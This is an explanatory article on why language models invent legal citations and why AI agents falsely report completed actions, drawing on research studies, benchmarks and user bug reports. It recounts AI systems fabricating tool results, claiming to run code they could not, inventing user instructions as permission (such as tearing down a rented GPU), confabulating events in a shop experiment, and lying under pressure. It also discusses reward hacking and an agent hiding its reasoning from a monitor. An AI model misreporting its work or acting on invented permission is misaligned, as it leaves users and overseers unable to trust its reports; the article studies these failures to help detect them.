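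They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* exceeds *t*. The table gives the expected score for answering at four penalties. Abstaining scores zero in every column.

| Probability that the answer is correct | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
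|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are unavoidable only for calibrated base models, so the mathematics doesn't prevent new grading rules from helping. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, but it adds that greater accuracy alone won't eliminate them, because some questions have no available answer however capable the model is.

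A more serious problem with the grading argument is that an incentive to guess doesn't prove that the incentive caused the guessing. Developers don't simply train models on benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods have reduced hallucinations. There is some evidence that the proposed remedy works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not that ordinary training rewards made it guess.

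Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to test the cause more directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to track. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks well sourced, and an evaluator who doesn't look up the sources can't tell invented ones from real ones. He put 900 questions on American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine to models with publicly available weights (the numbers set during training). A third asked for well-known sources, a third for real but little-cited ones, and a third for sources that do not exist. He compared versions of the same models saved at different stages of training.

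Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. This doesn't contradict the argument that errors begin in pretraining, since a base model that ignores the question and cites nothing can't invent a citation. Changing only the prompt gave a clearer result. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not, overall, in the base ones. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 when Naboulsi added three more model versions. Asking for citations also increased fabrication more than asking for a longer answer did, by 28.4 points in his corrected analysis and 12.6 in his preregistered one.

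He had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, because plain instruction-following could explain the same results. A model that has learned to comply with requests will write something that looks like a citation when someone asks for one, even if nobody rewarded it for bluffing. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study also relies on a language model to judge whether citations exist, and that model's judgments were checked against labels from a single person.

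The effect of the prompt matters for legal work, whatever its cause. Naboulsi's evidence suggests that requests for supporting cases, like Schwartz's in *Mata*, are among the most likely to produce invented cases.

### Legal documents are easy to imitate

Kalai and colleagues contrast patterns that a model can learn from examples, such as spelling, with arbitrary facts. Legal documents contain many of both. A complaint has a caption naming the court and the parties, a case number, numbered allegations and a demand for relief, in much the same order each time. A citation to an American ruling gives the parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of reports, a page, a court and a year. A model can learn these formats from thousands of examples, but it can't learn from them who sued whom in a case it has never encountered.

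This probably explains why invented rulings look convincing even though their contents are false. For instance, a model that has learned the format of federal civil case numbers can predict the year and the letters "cv", but not the serial number. It will fill in some number anyway, and because courts number their cases consecutively, that number will often belong to another case, as happened in both *Walters* and *Mata*.

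The format also makes it harder to be vague. Kalai and colleagues note that a bluff tends to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than the safer "sometime in autumn". A person writing informally about a dispute can say that it went to court a few years ago, but a citation has a place for the year and the page, and published rulings almost never omit them. A model that continues the pattern will therefore supply both. This is an inference from how the models work. Naboulsi's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the document's format, since he tested requests for citations.

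### When the document is missing

In Riehl's case, by contrast, the complaint was real but missing from the model's context. In ordinary text, a summary is the most likely continuation after a web address and a request for a summary, since people rarely publish a page saying they couldn't open a link. Unless post-training has taught the model to notice that the document is missing, it can write a summary from the few clues it has, such as the words in the address and the names in the conversation.

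*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by giving three sets of questions to ten small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first set required the model to combine several documents, and some questions were missing a document needed to answer them. The second paired questions with passages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. The third contained general questions, some with no definitive answer.

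For each question, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the scores the model gave to possible first words just before it wrote one. They took the highest score for any word that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for any word that could begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference predicted that the model would answer, and this prediction matched the full response 97.6% of the time. On average across models, the difference was positive for 27% of the questions they could not have answered properly, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%.

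These tests gave the models more information than a bare link does, and the models were far smaller than commercial chatbots. But the results fit the change in ChatGPT's answers when Riehl sent the same link twice. Even if a model can detect that a document is missing, it may not report this every time.

### The signal that a name is familiar

Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether they answer or abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, and found patterns of internal activity that distinguish people and things the model recognizes from those it does not. The researchers then changed the strength of these patterns while the model was running. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern in the smallest chat model made it refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player.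 Strengthening the "known" pattern slightly reduced refusals and could induce a hallucination. The patterns came from the base model but had the same effect in the chat version, which suggests that post-training made use of existing patterns.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Declining to answer seemed to be the model's default, and activity associated with familiar names suppressed it. This works well when the model has information to go with the name, but it can recognize a name without having the requested fact. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. They attributed this to his name being familiar enough to switch off the default refusal.

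Nguyen and colleagues looked more generally for the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or abstains, and found that a median of about 5% of the components they examined did so. Components that favour answering mostly act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. When the researchers amplified the first group tenfold, the models almost never abstained on questions they could answer. Amplifying the second group a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers. This is hard to reconcile with the Gemma 2 result, where boosting a single signal produced almost total refusal, though the two experiments changed different things inside the models.

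A model therefore often contains information that a question is unanswerable, even when its output doesn't reflect it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the relevant components and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own preference, and the gains also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

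*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that one group of models often answered "unknown" when given an obscure name, while another group always produced a confident biography. Asking the second group about a private person's legal history would be risky.

Walters's name may have been familiar enough to GPT-3.5 Turbo to suppress a refusal without retrieving any facts about a lawsuit. This might explain the accusation against him, but outside researchers can't check because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

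### Measured error rates on legal questions

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reported the first large measurements of how often models hallucinate about American law. Dahl and colleagues asked models questions with checkable answers about randomly chosen federal cases, and the models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Errors were more common for federal district courts, where most cases begin, than for the Supreme Court, and more common for obscure cases than for prominent ones. We would expect this pattern from the singleton argument, although the study didn't measure how often each case appeared in training data. The models tested had no search tools and are now several generations old.

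Magesh and colleagues (2025) then tested commercial legal research products that search a database before answering. Naboulsi gives the products' hallucination rates as 17% to 33% and lists them among rates of fabricated citations. But Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that got the law wrong or cited a real source for something it did not support, so the figures don't measure how often the products invented cases.

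These products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's context, and the model writes an answer from them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight such systems in August 2026, combining four models with two search methods, BM25 and E5. BM25 matches keywords, and E5 uses a neural network to match meanings. The systems answered 317 questions about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and about Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives results for six of the eight. The "unsupported" columns are meant to count answers with at least one claim that the reference material contradicts or fails to support. The "contradicted" columns are meant to count only answers with at least one contradicted claim.

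| Model and search method | GDPR, unsupported | GDPR, contradicted | Civil code, unsupported | Civil code, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5, E5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4, BM25 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4, E5 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 29.5% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, E5 | 48.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% | 27.9% |

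The best result, 8.3% for GPT-5 on the civil code, is probably too low an estimate of how often that system got the law wrong. Every contradicted claim should also count as unsupported, so for each body of law the second figure (contradicted claims) can't be higher than the first (unsupported claims) if both come from the same comparison. For several systems it is higher, and for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is twice as high. The two columns may use different reference texts.

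Switching GPT-5's search method from BM25 to E5 raised its rate of unsupported answers by about 16 points on the GDPR and 14 on the civil code. With E5, GPT-5 gave unsupported answers more often than the much older GPT-4.

A longer answer also has more chances to include an unsupported claim. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 separate claims per answer on the GDPR. On average, only 1.5% of them were unsupported, but one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim. The one-in-five figure matters more to a lawyer who copies a whole answer into a brief.

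Das and colleagues tested models on statutes and regulations, not case citations, and their newest model, GPT-5, was a year old. Later models with better search may well do better. The study's results are more useful for showing what kinds of error remain when a model is given documents to work from than for estimating current error rates.

### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval can supply the missing document. If the system finds the complaint and puts it in the context, the model can summarize the actual text, as ChatGPT did in Riehl's first conversation. Retrieval also helps with obscure facts, because an answer no longer depends on how often a case appeared in the training data. The software can also block citations to rulings that aren't in its database.

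The search can still return the wrong document, and the model can misread the right one. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a set of test questions based on recent American appeals, focuses on misreading. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation, in parentheses, of what the case decided. The questions use such explanations from real briefs, slightly altered to make false claims about real authorities, and models must detect the change. Charlotin's database contains many errors of this kind.

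Questions that contain a false assumption are also difficult. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on them in a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts. For example, a user might ask for the ruling in which a court adopted a particular rule when no court ever did. The search will probably return rulings on related subjects, and the model then has to reject the premise instead of adapting one of those rulings to fit it.

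Kalai and colleagues say their grading argument applies equally to models with and without search. If a search finds nothing useful and the benchmark gives no credit for admitting it, guessing still has the higher expected score.

An empty search result can also make a real document look invented. Naboulsi's automated judge used live web searches to decide whether cited works were real. When those searches deteriorated during the study, the judge failed to confirm some works that existed and became more likely to label them fabricated. He therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. A legal assistant that takes every failed search as proof of absence could similarly report that a real lawsuit does not exist.

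## How an agent comes to report something it did not do

An agent's report can become false at several points in its work. The agent may never make the tool call it reports, or may make the call but never get the result. It may get a result and draw the wrong conclusion from it. During a long task, it may treat something it invented earlier as fact, and when several agents work together, one may repeat another's false claim.

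### Describing a tool call that never happened

In April 2025 Transluce, an AI research organization, published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This version had no tool for running code. People and AI "investigator" agents held more than 1,000 conversations with o3, and Transluce searched the transcripts for surprising behaviour. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the numbers into its answer.

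The model had no tools in these conversations, so its context contained a question but no tool result. People who publish a calculated figure often mention the software they used, so a model that gives such a figure is likely to add a sentence about running a script. This probably explains the claim about the laptop, though Transluce's transcripts aren't enough to prove it. We also can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users would have seen the claim, because the investigators were looking for odd behaviour. Transluce found that two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, also misrepresented their capabilities.

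When users challenged o3, it defended the false claim with elaborate justifications. The claim was already part of the conversation, and explaining how the program ran fits such a conversation better than suddenly admitting that there was no program. The model may also have lost its earlier reasoning. Edward James Young compared several developers' documentation on this. He quotes OpenAI documentation that describes a system that carries inputs and outputs forward but discards reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, older Claude models lose the reasoning from previous turns, while Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions of each keep it by default. A model that has lost its reasoning and is asked how it got a number can see only the number and its own earlier explanation. Transluce suggested this as one possible cause of o3's behaviour. Lost reasoning could explain why o3 kept defending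 the claim, but not why o3 first made it, before any reasoning had been discarded.

An agent can also try to call a tool and fail to produce a call. Some users of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, reported that it garbled the marker that opens a tool call. The software then didn't recognize the request, so the file names and other arguments appeared in the chat as ordinary text. The agent carried on as if the call had succeeded. After one such failure, the model tended to copy the broken format from earlier in the session. The trace of such a session contains no tool call, just as if the agent had never tried to make one.

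### Filling in a missing result

Other user reports about Opus 4.8 concern calls that the model did make. They come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a model request several operations at once. If one failed, the software could cancel the rest and return only a cancellation notice or an empty result. Users reported that the model sometimes wrote the output it expected instead, and in one report it also invented an instruction from the user.

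The original reports are on the public GitHub page where users post problems with Claude Code. The most relevant are number 63538, on invented output after a cancellation, and number 63884, on results that the model described before parallel tasks had finished. Yurukusa (2026), in *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, summarizes several others. In the clearest, a user wanted the price of a flight. The model answered $891 per person, or $1,782 for two, before the search had returned anything. The search then gave a price of about $645 per person. (Yurukusa describes the invented price as roughly double the real one, but it was about 38% higher.)

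When the model wrote that answer, its context contained a request for a price and its own search call, but no price. Answers about flights normally include a price, so the model generated a plausible one. In other reports, the model wrote that it would not do this again, then did it in the next turn. Writing this only adds text to the context and doesn't make the software hold back the answer until the search result arrives.

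A guide by the same author, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), says the cancellations create the gaps that the model fills. This seems plausible but incomplete. Users had complained about the same cancellations with Opus 4.5, so cancellations alone can't explain a problem that people associate with Opus 4.8. The software has since changed so that a failed command no longer cancels the other calls in its batch, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026). But Yurukusa describes two later reports of phantom actions, from 10 and 12 June. In the first, a user searched the raw log for a tool call that the model claimed to have made and found none. In the second, the model claimed to have published a software release and edited files, but the logs contained no matching calls. If those reports are accurate, the model could invent an action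 without a cancelled call.

Anthropic's change to the cancellations doesn't confirm that its model invented results. An anonymous website, The Prompt Shelf (2026), wrote in June that Anthropic had acknowledged other Opus 4.8 problems but not this one. The site isn't a strong source, because it calls the bugs "confirmed" when it means that users reported them. It also differs from Yurukusa on both the number of tokens and the normal amount in a separate complaint about token use. Yurukusa has a commercial interest, since the guide advertises a $19 handbook on catching such false claims. The reports agree on the general pattern but are so far only user reports.

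They also appear to conflict with Anthropic's launch announcement, which called honesty one of the model's most prominent improvements. Anthropic's technical report on Opus 4.8 also described an overall decline in misleading claims of success. Both accounts could be true, because a model can make fewer false claims on average and still make them in particular circumstances, and a page of bug reports doesn't record the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

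In other cases the agent receives a result but reports something else. *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, by Wu Long, describes a user report about OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. A user had asked for a script that would read a data file and output basic statistics. The software returned an error because it couldn't find Python, the language the script needed. Although the error message was in the model's context, the agent gave column names and row counts and wrote that the script was saved in the user's workspace, where no such file existed.

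### Drawing the wrong conclusion from a real page

An agent can also correctly describe what it sees but misinterpret it. An independent experimenter asked a browser agent running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to log in to a practice website, where a successful login replaces the "Login" link with a "Logout" link. In one run, the agent typed the username and password and clicked the login button, which logged it in. It then noted that the Logout link was present, "indicating a successful login", and clicked that link, which logged it out. Its final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

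At that point the context held the goal, the agent's earlier notes and the current page, which contained a Login link. The agent accurately copied that fact into a sentence of the same form as its earlier note, but the fact now proved the opposite. The website had carried out the agent's commands, so there was no error message, and the run ended normally. The experimenter caught the mistake only because, after the agent stopped, a separate program checked the page against a condition that was set in advance and that the agent never saw.

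Over eight sessions, the agent logged itself out and reported success in 34 of 89 runs. The experimenter then added three harmless links to the top of the page, which moved Logout from first position to fourth, and the failure did not occur in 26 further runs. The agent still didn't recognize that it had finished and took the same extra step, but the link it now clicked was harmless. Another model, Mistral Small, never clicked Logout on the original page, so the link's position can't be the whole cause.

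Agents did better at reporting more obvious failures. When the experimenter ended the session partway through the task, Mistral Small noticed and reported in 18 of 20 runs that the login page had come back. In two other runs with an interrupted session, an agent took the correct steps but then cited evidence of success that was no longer valid. All of these results come from one person's work on a single small task. Nobody can now repeat the main result in the same way, because the company that hosted the Llama model for the experimenter has withdrawn it.

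### Carrying an invention forward

An agent that works for weeks can write an invented event into its notes and later read it as a record of something that happened, so the error can outlast the conversation where it began. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers over Slack, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes.

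On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

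Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security told it that someone had modified it as an April Fools' joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

Correcting Claudius about Sarah hadn't stopped it from inventing things. The conversation with her and the employee's denial were both now in the text the model was continuing, and it made up more history with Andon Labs that fit them. The invented meeting with security was potentially more dangerous because it was in the notes. Anyone who later read only the notes, including Claudius, would have found a calm account that looked no different from one of a real meeting. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered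 the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. We therefore can't say how much the notes contributed.

An agent can also invent a user's instruction and treat it as permission to act. dwyer.co.za's *Claude mixes up* collects user reports of Claude writing an instruction to itself and then attributing it to the user. In one, Claude decided that the user's typing errors were intentional, published the work with the errors in it, and insisted that the user had said so. In another, it wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a rented AI computer, and later claimed that this was the user's instruction. The author regards confusion about who said what as a separate kind of fault from hallucination. For a checker the effect is much the same, except that the agent has invented the permission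 rather than the action, so an accurate record of the tool call wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Passing a false claim to another agent

Suppose Maria Ortega uses two agents for her small-claims case, one to file documents and one to track deadlines. The filing agent sends the message "Complaint filed today", although the court has received nothing. The second agent's context contains this message but not the trace of the filing agent's actions, which would show that the message is false. The second agent adds a hearing to Ortega's calendar and sends her an update. She has heard from two agents that the complaint was filed, but the second relied on the first agent's false message.

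The Prompt Shelf describes user reports that show how this might happen in software work. Opus 4.8 reportedly claimed that tests now covered 95% of a program, up from 70%, although no tool had measured this. It then saved its changes with a note citing a test run that never happened. The note stays in the project's history, where another agent could take it for a record of a real test. But the reports don't describe a second agent acting on the note, and they have the same weaknesses as the other reports about this model.

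In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added an agent called Seymour as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius giving away so many discounts and free items. Discounts fell by about 80%. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, and it tripled the number of refunds. This suggests that giving a second agent the job of supervising doesn't make it a strict or independent check, although these were business decisions and not false claims about completed work.

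A false claim can spread further where agents read messages from strangers, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Human institutions have a similar weakness, and the invented *Twigg* ruling got into a California court order because two lawyers and a judge each failed to look it up. A second agent could do better by querying the court's docket itself, but the useful evidence would then be the docket, not the agreement between the two agents.

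### Confabulation, rewarded reports or deception

People disagree about why agents make these false reports. One explanation is confabulation, a term from psychology for filling a gap in memory with an invented account, without intending to mislead. On this view, the model produces the most likely report of a finished task. A second explanation extends the reward-hacking argument from citations to agents' reports. If the people or programs grading an agent mostly see its final message, a confident claim of success can score well whether or not it is true. The third explanation is deliberate deception, in which the model has information that its claim is false but makes it anyway to mislead.

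These explanations can overlap. Training might reward a habit of writing "all tests pass" after every repair, and a model could follow that habit without any information about the tests. The same reward could teach a model to hide failures it has detected.

The fabricated reports from o3 led one commentator to object to the word "hallucination", because people had used it both for outright lies and for cases where the model seemed unaware of a problem. Telling these apart first requires knowing whether the model had the information. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with what it says about the same fact when it has none. Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't more honest. Most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. This is good evidence that models can contradict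 answers they give elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that a particular agent was doing so when it reported a task complete.

A checker could adapt this method to an agent. After Ortega's agent reports that it has filed her complaint, the checker could give the saved trace to a fresh copy of the same model and ask repeatedly whether the trace contains a successful submission. If the answer is always no, the original model probably had enough information to avoid the false claim, though it could still have failed to use that information out of habit.

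The reasoning a model writes before its answer sometimes gives more direct evidence. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*, researchers asked o1-preview in 2024 for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open web addresses, but it went ahead with the request without telling the user. This is stronger evidence of deception than the laptop claims, because the model had stated the relevant limitation. It still doesn't show that the model aimed to mislead the user, since a model trained to satisfy requests might have done the same without that aim.

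The absence of such an admission in the reasoning proves little. In an earlier study by the experimenter who ran the login test, monitoring an agent's reasoning caught every kind of deception tested, but caught none once the agent had a reason to hide its reasoning.

Researchers can also look for a hidden signal inside the model, as Nguyen and colleagues did for unanswerable questions, or change a model's instructions and see whether its reports improve. Anthropic compared ways of making models more honest, using models that generate statements they believe to be false. Two of the most effective were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. If a request for honesty alone makes an agent admit that it never ran a test, the agent was already able to admit it. To test the reward explanation, developers would have to train otherwise identical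 agents with and without a penalty for false reports. Anthropic acknowledged in its technical report on Opus 4.8 that none of its tests specifically looked for behaviour aimed at scoring well in training, so the decline it found in misleading claims of success doesn't show whether the reward explanation is right.

The login case looks most like confabulation. An agent hiding that it had logged out would have little reason to cite the Login link, which reveals the failure. The invented flight price would also be a poor lie, since the real price was about to appear in the same conversation. The OpenClaw report is harder to classify. The error was in the context, so the model could have reported it accurately, but we have no evidence of how it used that information. Claudius's claimed meeting with security was a convenient excuse, but claiming to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' house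 brought it no obvious benefit. To a human reader, o3's elaborate excuses look like lies, but they are also a likely continuation of a conversation in which it had already claimed to have a laptop.

Ortega doesn't need to know which of the three explanations is right to find out whether she has a lawsuit. If the docket is empty, the agent's claim is false, and the remedy is to file the complaint. The cause matters more to the developer, who has to decide whether to repair the software, change the training or stop using the model.

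Whether a false report is confabulated or deceptive can also matter to someone who checks only some of an agent's work. Confabulated errors in a random sample should be representative of the errors in the rest. A deceptive agent that could tell which tasks would be checked might report accurately on those and falsely on others, or might try to alter the evidence. The checker can guard against both by choosing tasks unpredictably and using records the agent can't write to.

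### Asking the agent whether it is sure

Users who doubt a report often ask the agent to confirm it. Unless the agent makes a new tool call, its answer contains no new information from the external system. The model writes the answer from the same context as before, which now includes its false claim. ChatGPT told both Riehl and Schwartz that its invented documents were genuine, and o3 also invented reasons to support its claims.

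The value of a confirmation depends on how much more often an agent says yes when it has done the work than when it hasn't. Suppose Ortega thinks there is an 80% chance that her agent filed the complaint. Suppose also, for illustration, that the agent says "Yes, I'm sure" 99% of the time when it has filed and 90% of the time when it hasn't. A yes is then only 1.1 times as likely if the agent filed than if it didn't. Hearing it moves her odds from 4 to 1 to 4.4 to 1, or from 80% to about 81%. If an agent claims success every time, its claim doesn't help anyone tell whether it succeeded. In 160 undisturbed runs of the browser experiment, covering four tasks, no agent reported that it had failed.

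An agent's denial is also unreliable. When an employee questioned the shop's discounts, Claudius called it "an excellent point" and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A model that tends to agree with the user may withdraw a true claim when challenged or repeat a false one when the user sounds satisfied.

Requiring an agent to confirm an action in set words doesn't prove that it acted. *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a standing instruction for Claude to read a file and then write exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md", in a passage headed "Claude lied to me". The model can copy that sentence from the instruction without opening the file.

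The Prompt Shelf recommends making the agent paste its raw test output, on the grounds that this is harder to fabricate than a general claim of success. Like a pasted filing confirmation, the output helps only if someone compares it with the software's own log.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* gives better advice, which is to rerun the command on its own or reopen the file. If Ortega's agent answers her question by searching the court's docket, she can learn something from the search result. She should read that result in the software's own record, because the agent's summary could be wrong too.

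## How often agents report success falsely

Knowing how often agents falsely report actions would help Maria Ortega decide how far to rely on "I have filed your complaint." Researchers estimate this by collecting many agents' reports and comparing each one with evidence that the agent didn't write. Some use the trace and others use the final state of the external system, and the two catch different errors. If Ortega's brother had filed the complaint, only the trace would show that the agent hadn't. If the agent's tool had returned success but changed nothing, only the docket would show that the complaint was never filed.

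Published rates of false success reports range from 0% to 89%. Models differ a great deal, but much of this range comes from researchers using different denominators.

### Percentages of what?

Advani studied attempts by eight models at tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or refunding an order. Software compares the final state of each simulation with the state the task requires. Of 9,876 attempts, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent's closing message claimed success. Those 616 false successes give at least three different rates:

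| Divide 616 by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 9,876 | 6.2% |
| Failed attempts | 1,730 | 35.6% |
| Claims of success, if every successful attempt also ended with one | 8,762 | 7.0% |

To estimate how many of its customers will get a false report, a company needs the share of all attempts that end in one. The share of failed attempts that end in a false report measures how an agent behaves after something has gone wrong, and it can stay the same while the agent gets much better at the tasks. Someone reading a message that says "done" needs the share of such messages that are false. Advani's headline figures are shares of failures, so a reader who takes them for the chance that a given message is false will be far too pessimistic.

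*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 162 of 435 reports (37%) had at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The paper doesn't give the share of individual claims that were bad in this way, but the accuracy scores it publishes for an automated detector are consistent only with 484 bad claims out of 2,356, or 21%. The detector was tested on 409 reports with about six claims each. If bad claims were scattered at random, roughly three quarters of the reports would contain one. The actual share is about half that, so the bad claims were concentrated in a minority of reports.

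### After a task has failed

The late-2025 and early-2026 models in Advani's tau2-bench data differed widely in how often they claimed success when they had failed. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by type of task, from 45% in airline and 47% in retail to only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer, like the agent, can check and change things. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such set of tasks and produced just 15 false successes.

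The weakest part of the tau2-bench figures is how Advani decided what counts as a claim. A program searched each closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been", and for admissions such as "unable to". Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labelled ambiguous and make up 21% of failures. If all of those were false claims, the overall rate would be 56% instead of 36%. An agent can also fail a task but report truthfully what it did. If it refunds $245 when the rules allow $200, it has failed, but "I have refunded $245" is true. A human reader who saw the full record confirmed 92 of 100 cases that the program had labelled false success, so such cases probably make up only a small part of the total.

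Advani's other data set doesn't require interpreting the agent's language. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, and separate tests check what changed in the apps. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani left them out. With the other two designs, agents reported success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs where they reported a status (76%). DeepSeekCoder had the highest rate of any model, at 89%.

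These figures are weak evidence about current agents, because the newest model in the AppWorld data is GPT-4o, from 2024. They also leave out 1,042 runs in which agents of these two designs stopped without writing any status. Counting those as failures without a false claim lowers the rate from 76% to 49%.

Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70% on the hardest. The requests that best predicted a false claim mostly read data, which suggests that the agent looked through the apps, changed little or nothing and reported that it had finished. On the easiest tasks, agents made an average of 23 requests before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure. On hard tasks, they made more requests before a false claim (51) than before admitting failure (34).

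### When the agent can see the error

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report a tool failure when they have been shown the error. In each of 100 invented tasks, the model received a user's request and the failed result, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and only had to write the reply. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and human annotators scored all 3,600 replies.

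| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to claim anything unsupported | Required to fill in a four-part form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

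The figures are rates of false success. The form asked for the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action.

The high rates in the first column depend heavily on the mix of requests. A fifth of the tasks used neutral wording, and the rest put pressure on the model. For the three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), the rate of false success reached 85% when the user forced a choice between answers, and false success was also common when the user wanted the failure hidden. The rate was close to zero with neutral wording, with urgent requests and when the user expected a particular answer. Forced-choice tasks account for 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in these models' average. A user who asks an ordinary question after a plain error message will therefore see far fewer false reports than the table suggests.

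The improvement with the form is large and appears in every model. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, rules and layout all at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. The annotators could also recognize the form from its layout, and Zhu and colleagues report no second annotation of the same replies. More seriously, the tool failed in every task, so a model that never claimed to have finished anything would score perfectly on false success, and the experiment can't show whether the form makes agents withhold true reports of success.

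### Reports from real programming work

Yang and colleagues studied recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, rather than the invented tasks that benchmarks use. They randomly chose several hundred sessions, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the earlier conversation and tool records. One author labelled the claims and another checked the labels.

Besides false claims of success, the researchers' rate of 37% includes wrong explanations, wrong counts, and claims that may be true but that the agent had no evidence for. The rate may also be too low, because the researchers couldn't settle some claims from the records and didn't count them as bad. The sessions come from programmers who agreed to publish their logs, and who may not work like everyone else.

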